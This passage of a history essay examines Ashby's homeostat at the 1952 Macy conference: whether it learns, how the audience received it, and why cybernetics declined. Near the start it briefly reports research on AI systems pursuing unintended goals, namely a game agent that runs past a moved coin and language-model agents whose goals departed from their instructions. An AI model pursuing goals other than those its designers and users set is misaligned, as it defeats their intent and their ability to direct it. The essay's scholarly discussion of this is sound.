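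Training also usually separates the standard from the finished system. The homeostat's relays stay connected and start a new search whenever a needle goes too far, but designers commonly fix a trained system's weights and remove the reward after training. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the fixed policy it produces, which won't adapt if the effects of its actions change. A homeostat with its uniselectors disconnected wouldn't adapt either. If it were resting at the setting that needed the glass fibre, removing the fibre would send its needles to the ends of their troughs, and no new search would begin.

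A fixed policy can also competently pursue something its designers didn't intend. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had both earned the reward during training, which had produced a program that went right.

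The words "in general" in Kenton and colleagues' verdict matter for language models. If a user tells a model that two commands have swapped effects, the model can swap the commands in its next reply, even though its weights are fixed. It passes the test that the thermostat fails, and it needs no blind search because it can use what the user told it.

Rajcic and Søgaard mention studies in which language-model agents formed goals that departed from their instructions. The fact that nobody gave the agents these goals does not show that the goals are their own. Suppose wear causes one of the homeostat's relays to close at 30 degrees instead of 45. The machine will then keep the corresponding needle within a limit that Ashby never chose and may not know about. That limit is no longer Ashby's goal, but wear in a relay is a poor reason to call it the homeostat's.

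## Who was persuaded at the meeting

The speakers in New York argued about whether the homeostat learns, but not about whose goals it has. Historians still disagree about how that argument ended. Some describe a sceptical audience that mocked Ashby, while others describe one that came to accept his view. The main evidence is an edited transcript and a few entries in Ashby's private journal.

### What the transcript can show

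The homeostat session takes up pages 73 to 108 of the ninth conference's *Transactions*. The transcript shows who made each remark and in what order, but it conveys tone poorly and leaves out anyone who listened without speaking.

At least ten listeners spoke. Seven of them, including Bigelow, Pitts and Hutchinson, had belonged to the core group at the first meeting in 1946, according to the American Society for Cybernetics. The other three, Wiesner, Young and Quastler, were guests. Founding members voiced both doubts about Ashby's machine and support for it, so the argument did not simply divide the old group from the newcomers.

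The chairman, McCulloch, also influenced who spoke. In his address to the tenth and last meeting in 1953, *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, he explained that he used to watch people's faces, guess which side they were on, and give "the malcontent the floor". This happened by accident at first, but he came to do it deliberately because it kept everyone alert. He said the transactions showed "nary a trace" of "those who understood and agreed".

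This habit could make a mostly friendly audience look hostile in print. Suppose 12 of 20 listeners agree with a speaker and 8 have doubts, and the chairman is three times as likely to call on any one doubter as on any one supporter. The doubters would then make 24 remarks for every 12 by supporters, or two thirds of the total.

McCulloch was exaggerating, because some people, including McCulloch himself, did express agreement during the homeostat session. His guesses from people's faces are also weak evidence. But his account is a good reason not to infer from the number of objections in the transcript that most of the audience objected.

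### Ashby's journal

On page 3732 of his journal, in the volume covering November 1951 to July 1952, Ashby wrote the words "highly successful". They can be read as his verdict on the talk, but they may describe his whole American trip, because ashby.info summarises this page and the next as the trip's itinerary: Boston, New York, Cambridge in Massachusetts, Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, Philadelphia and Washington. Ashby, a psychiatrist from a hospital in Gloucester, had just met Wiener and Shannon, and he could have called the trip highly successful even if one audience had given him a hard time.

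The itinerary also suggests that Ashby met Wiener in Cambridge and Shannon at Bell Laboratories, not at the conference, as the University of Illinois Archives' biographical note has it. Wiener no longer came to the meetings. Pitts spoke at the conference but is also listed under Cambridge, so Ashby probably saw him twice.

This second meeting may explain an entry on page 3738, where Ashby wrote that Pitts had "assured me" that the environment was well defined if it was a physical mechanism. In the printed exchange, Pitts said only that a definition could certainly be given. Ashby may have heard the reason later, in private. If so, Pitts's support was more than a passing remark, but the rest of the audience did not hear all of it.

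In his note about Bigelow, on page 3744, Ashby did name the conference. He wrote that Bigelow had been "very insistent" that random search had no virtue over systematic search. At his average rate of about 40 pages a month, he would have written this a week or two after the itinerary. ashby.info's *Searching*, which lists the pages Ashby indexed under that word, places the entry in a passage on information in the homeostat. He seems to have still been working on the objection after he went home, and he remembered Bigelow as an opponent.

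### Did the audience mock him?

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000), gives the harshest account of the session. As Venturelli (2016) reports it, Quastler, Pitts and Bigelow asked sarcastically whether Ashby would go so far as to claim that random search, or Brownian motion, was the best way for an organism to find new solutions. (Brownian motion is the jittering of tiny particles as molecules strike them.)

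Quastler said he believed that Dr. Ashby "would not claim" that random search was an organism's only mechanism for finding a favourable condition. The wording is polite in print. He may have meant it sarcastically, but we can't tell from the transcript. Ashby took the remark at face value and replied that he knew of no other way.

It is harder to see Pitts as a mocking critic. He took Ashby's side against Bigelow in the exchanges about the environment and about learning. He could still have made fun of random search, because someone can think that a machine learns but does so foolishly. Dupuy's account is therefore compatible with the printed defence of the homeostat, but Pitts does not belong among the people who rejected the machine.

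Dupuy thought the session exposed a contradiction within cybernetics between control and self-organisation. In control, an engineer decides what a system should do and designs its parts accordingly. In self-organisation, the parts act on one another until the system settles into an arrangement that nobody designed. Venturelli explains that a designer can't specify what one part will do when its behaviour depends on all the others.

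The homeostat is a poor example of a contradiction, however, because it combines the two. Ashby designed the relays and the limit of 45 degrees, and the machine found the setting. Bigelow's recorded objections were more specific than Dupuy's account suggests. He asked why a random search should be better than a systematic one and why finding a solution should count as learning. Someone who fully accepted self-organisation could ask both questions. Dupuy may be right about where cybernetics was heading, but that is his interpretation of the field, and the speakers did not describe their disagreement in those terms.

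John Johnston, in *The Allure of Machinic Life* (2008), treats Bigelow's doubt about learning as the dominant criticism. It drew the most effective replies, from Ashby, Pitts and McCulloch, but it came late, on pages 103 to 105, after long exchanges about the environment and about whether the machine resembled any animal. In his journal, Ashby recorded Bigelow's objection to random search instead.

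Venturelli connects Bigelow's doubt about whether the homeostat learns with a separate complaint, that it was unclear what the machine was supposed to represent. Bigelow made that complaint eight pages earlier, when he called the homeostat a replica of "heaven only knows what". Ashby could have answered it by naming an animal that searches as the homeostat does, but that would still have left open whether such an animal was learning.

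### A misunderstood model?

Venturelli suggests that the audience misunderstood what kind of model Ashby was presenting. On his reading, the homeostat was an existence proof, a single example showing that a machine made of ordinary parts could behave as if it had a purpose. Ashby did not mean its random switching as a direct account of how animals adapt. If he is right, Hutchinson's remark that invertebrates don't behave like the homeostat doesn't count against what Ashby was trying to show.

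Ashby's remarks in New York don't fit this defence of the machine, attractive as it is. When Hutchinson asked about the lower animals, Ashby accepted the comparison rather than answering that he was only showing what a machine could do, and his reply to Quastler was a claim about every organism. His listeners were therefore entitled to ask for evidence from animals. The defence does fit parts of his book, where he presents his mechanisms as idealised cases that may not correspond exactly to anything in a real brain.

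Andrew Pickering emphasises in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) that British cyberneticians such as Ashby saw the brain as an organ for acting in the world more than for thinking. This explains why Ashby spent so much of his talk on the environment, and why Klüver, who had found the environment missing from earlier models, welcomed it. Bigelow's resistance has to be explained differently, because an animal in a maze is also acting in the world, and Bigelow wanted to know what the homeostat did that was comparable.

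### Did anyone change their mind?

One scholar has argued that Ashby did persuade the audience. On this account, cyberneticians had already agreed to describe animals and machines by their behaviour alone. When Ashby answered Young by saying that the homeostat "behaves differently" after its search, he was applying their own principle, and they had to accept the result. The audience then began to defend the machine for him.

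The order of the remarks is evidence against the claim that Ashby's reply to Young persuaded Bigelow. The reply is on page 103, and Bigelow's sharpest attack on it, a comparison with a ball bearing in a box, is on page 104. Bigelow had therefore already heard the reply when he offered this counterexample. He also said that the box learned "in your sense", accepting Ashby's use of the word only for the sake of argument.

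"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology," the 1943 paper Bigelow wrote with Rosenblueth and Wiener, did not oblige him to agree with Ashby. It did not say that every lasting change in behaviour was learning. Bigelow could judge learning entirely by behaviour and still set a stricter standard for it than Ashby did.

The people who defended the homeostat at the end were not obviously converts. Pitts had sided with Ashby almost thirty pages earlier. McCulloch had invited Ashby to the conference and, in 1949, had given the opening talk at the Ratio Club, a London discussion group that Ashby helped found. Venturelli reports Pickering's finding that Ashby had been writing to both McCulloch and Bateson in the 1940s. Bateson took it for granted that Ashby's machine learned when he asked whether its learning resembled that of an ecological system.

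Hutchinson came closest to changing his mind. He had denied that the homeostat searched as an invertebrate does, but on page 106 he agreed "definitely" with Bateson's comparison. He did not withdraw his denial, and agreeing with Bateson did not require him to. Ashby answered Young's objection, but nothing quoted from the session shows whether the answer satisfied Young.

The interpretation of Bigelow's final position depends on the exchange about Shannon's mouse. Bigelow had just asked Pitts whether Pitts considered the homeostat a learning device "as it stands", which suggests that Bigelow still thought something was missing. McCulloch then asked Bigelow about the mouse, and Bigelow agreed that it was a learning device. McCulloch, not Bigelow, concluded that the homeostat was one "in just that sense". A quotation of Bigelow accepting that conclusion would support the claim that he was converted,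 but the account of a general conversion doesn't include one.

Bigelow's silence could mean that he had no answer, that he thought the comparison too weak to deserve one, or that someone else spoke first. McCulloch had made a good argument, and Bigelow may well have thought so too. But Bigelow had agreed only that the mouse learned, and he could still have rejected McCulloch's other premise, that the two machines do the same thing.

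Pitts's position is clearer. He thought the homeostat was a learning device, and he doesn't retract this in any of his quoted remarks from the session. But he was hardly enthusiastic when he called it "a bit better than" a box with a ball bearing in it. He may have regarded it as a very simple learner, which would fit both his answer to Bigelow and the sarcasm that Dupuy attributes to him.

The best evidence that anyone changed his mind comes from Ashby. In March 1952 he knew of no alternative to random search, but in 1953 he wrote in his journal that a brain could profit from regularities in its environment. He noted in another entry from that year, listed by ashby.info, that the homeostat's jerky process can be changed "through intermediates" into that of a thermostat. One such intermediate would be a machine that made small changes when a needle was slightly out of range and large ones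 when it was far out, because the size of the error would guide the correction. Ashby had moved towards his critics on search. It is impossible to say whether Bigelow's insistence was the cause, since Ashby's struggles with DAMS also gave him reasons to doubt that blind trial was enough.

### Did the episode harm cybernetics?

The scholar who thinks the audience was persuaded also thinks the session exposed a weakness in the foundations of cybernetics and helped bring about its collapse. On this view, if behaviour is all that matters, the homeostat's four boxes of switchgear are as good an example of adaptation as an animal, and cyberneticians were unwilling to accept that. The failure of DAMS then showed, in this account, that behaviour was not enough and that a machine's internal structure mattered too.

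The timing makes this superficially plausible, because only one more Macy conference followed and several important members missed it. But Wiener and von Neumann had left the group before Ashby arrived, so his talk can't have driven them away. McCulloch also recalled that the group had once grown so tired of far-fetched uses of feedback, one of its own ideas, that members agreed not to discuss it for the rest of a conference.

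McCulloch's 1953 address is the closest we have to a judgement from inside the group, and nothing in it suggests that the previous year's meeting was a disaster. He cautiously approved one of Ashby's ideas when he said, while discussing memory, that some change of organisation with use does occur, "perhaps as suggested by Ashby". His regrets were about other things, including the group's "theoretical incompetence" and Wiener's absence.

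Ashby's talk does not seem to have discredited cybernetics, since the field continued after 1953 and much of the later work built on his ideas. He published *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the Macy transcripts, directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois from 1958 to 1974, and Ashby joined him there in 1961. According to the University of Illinois Library's catalogue, the Air Force, the Navy and NASA paid for research at the laboratory. Ashby's work on self-organisation became one of the starting points for the research that von Foerster later called second-order cybernetics.

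Other explanations of the decline fit the dates better. Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch and Pitts around the end of 1951, which split the original group. From 1956, artificial intelligence, a rival programme based on digital computers and symbols, attracted much of the money and many of the students. Control engineering, information theory and computer science took over the most useful parts of cybernetics and became separate disciplines. Around 1970, new limits on what the American military could fund made work like that of von Foerster's laboratory harder to pay for.
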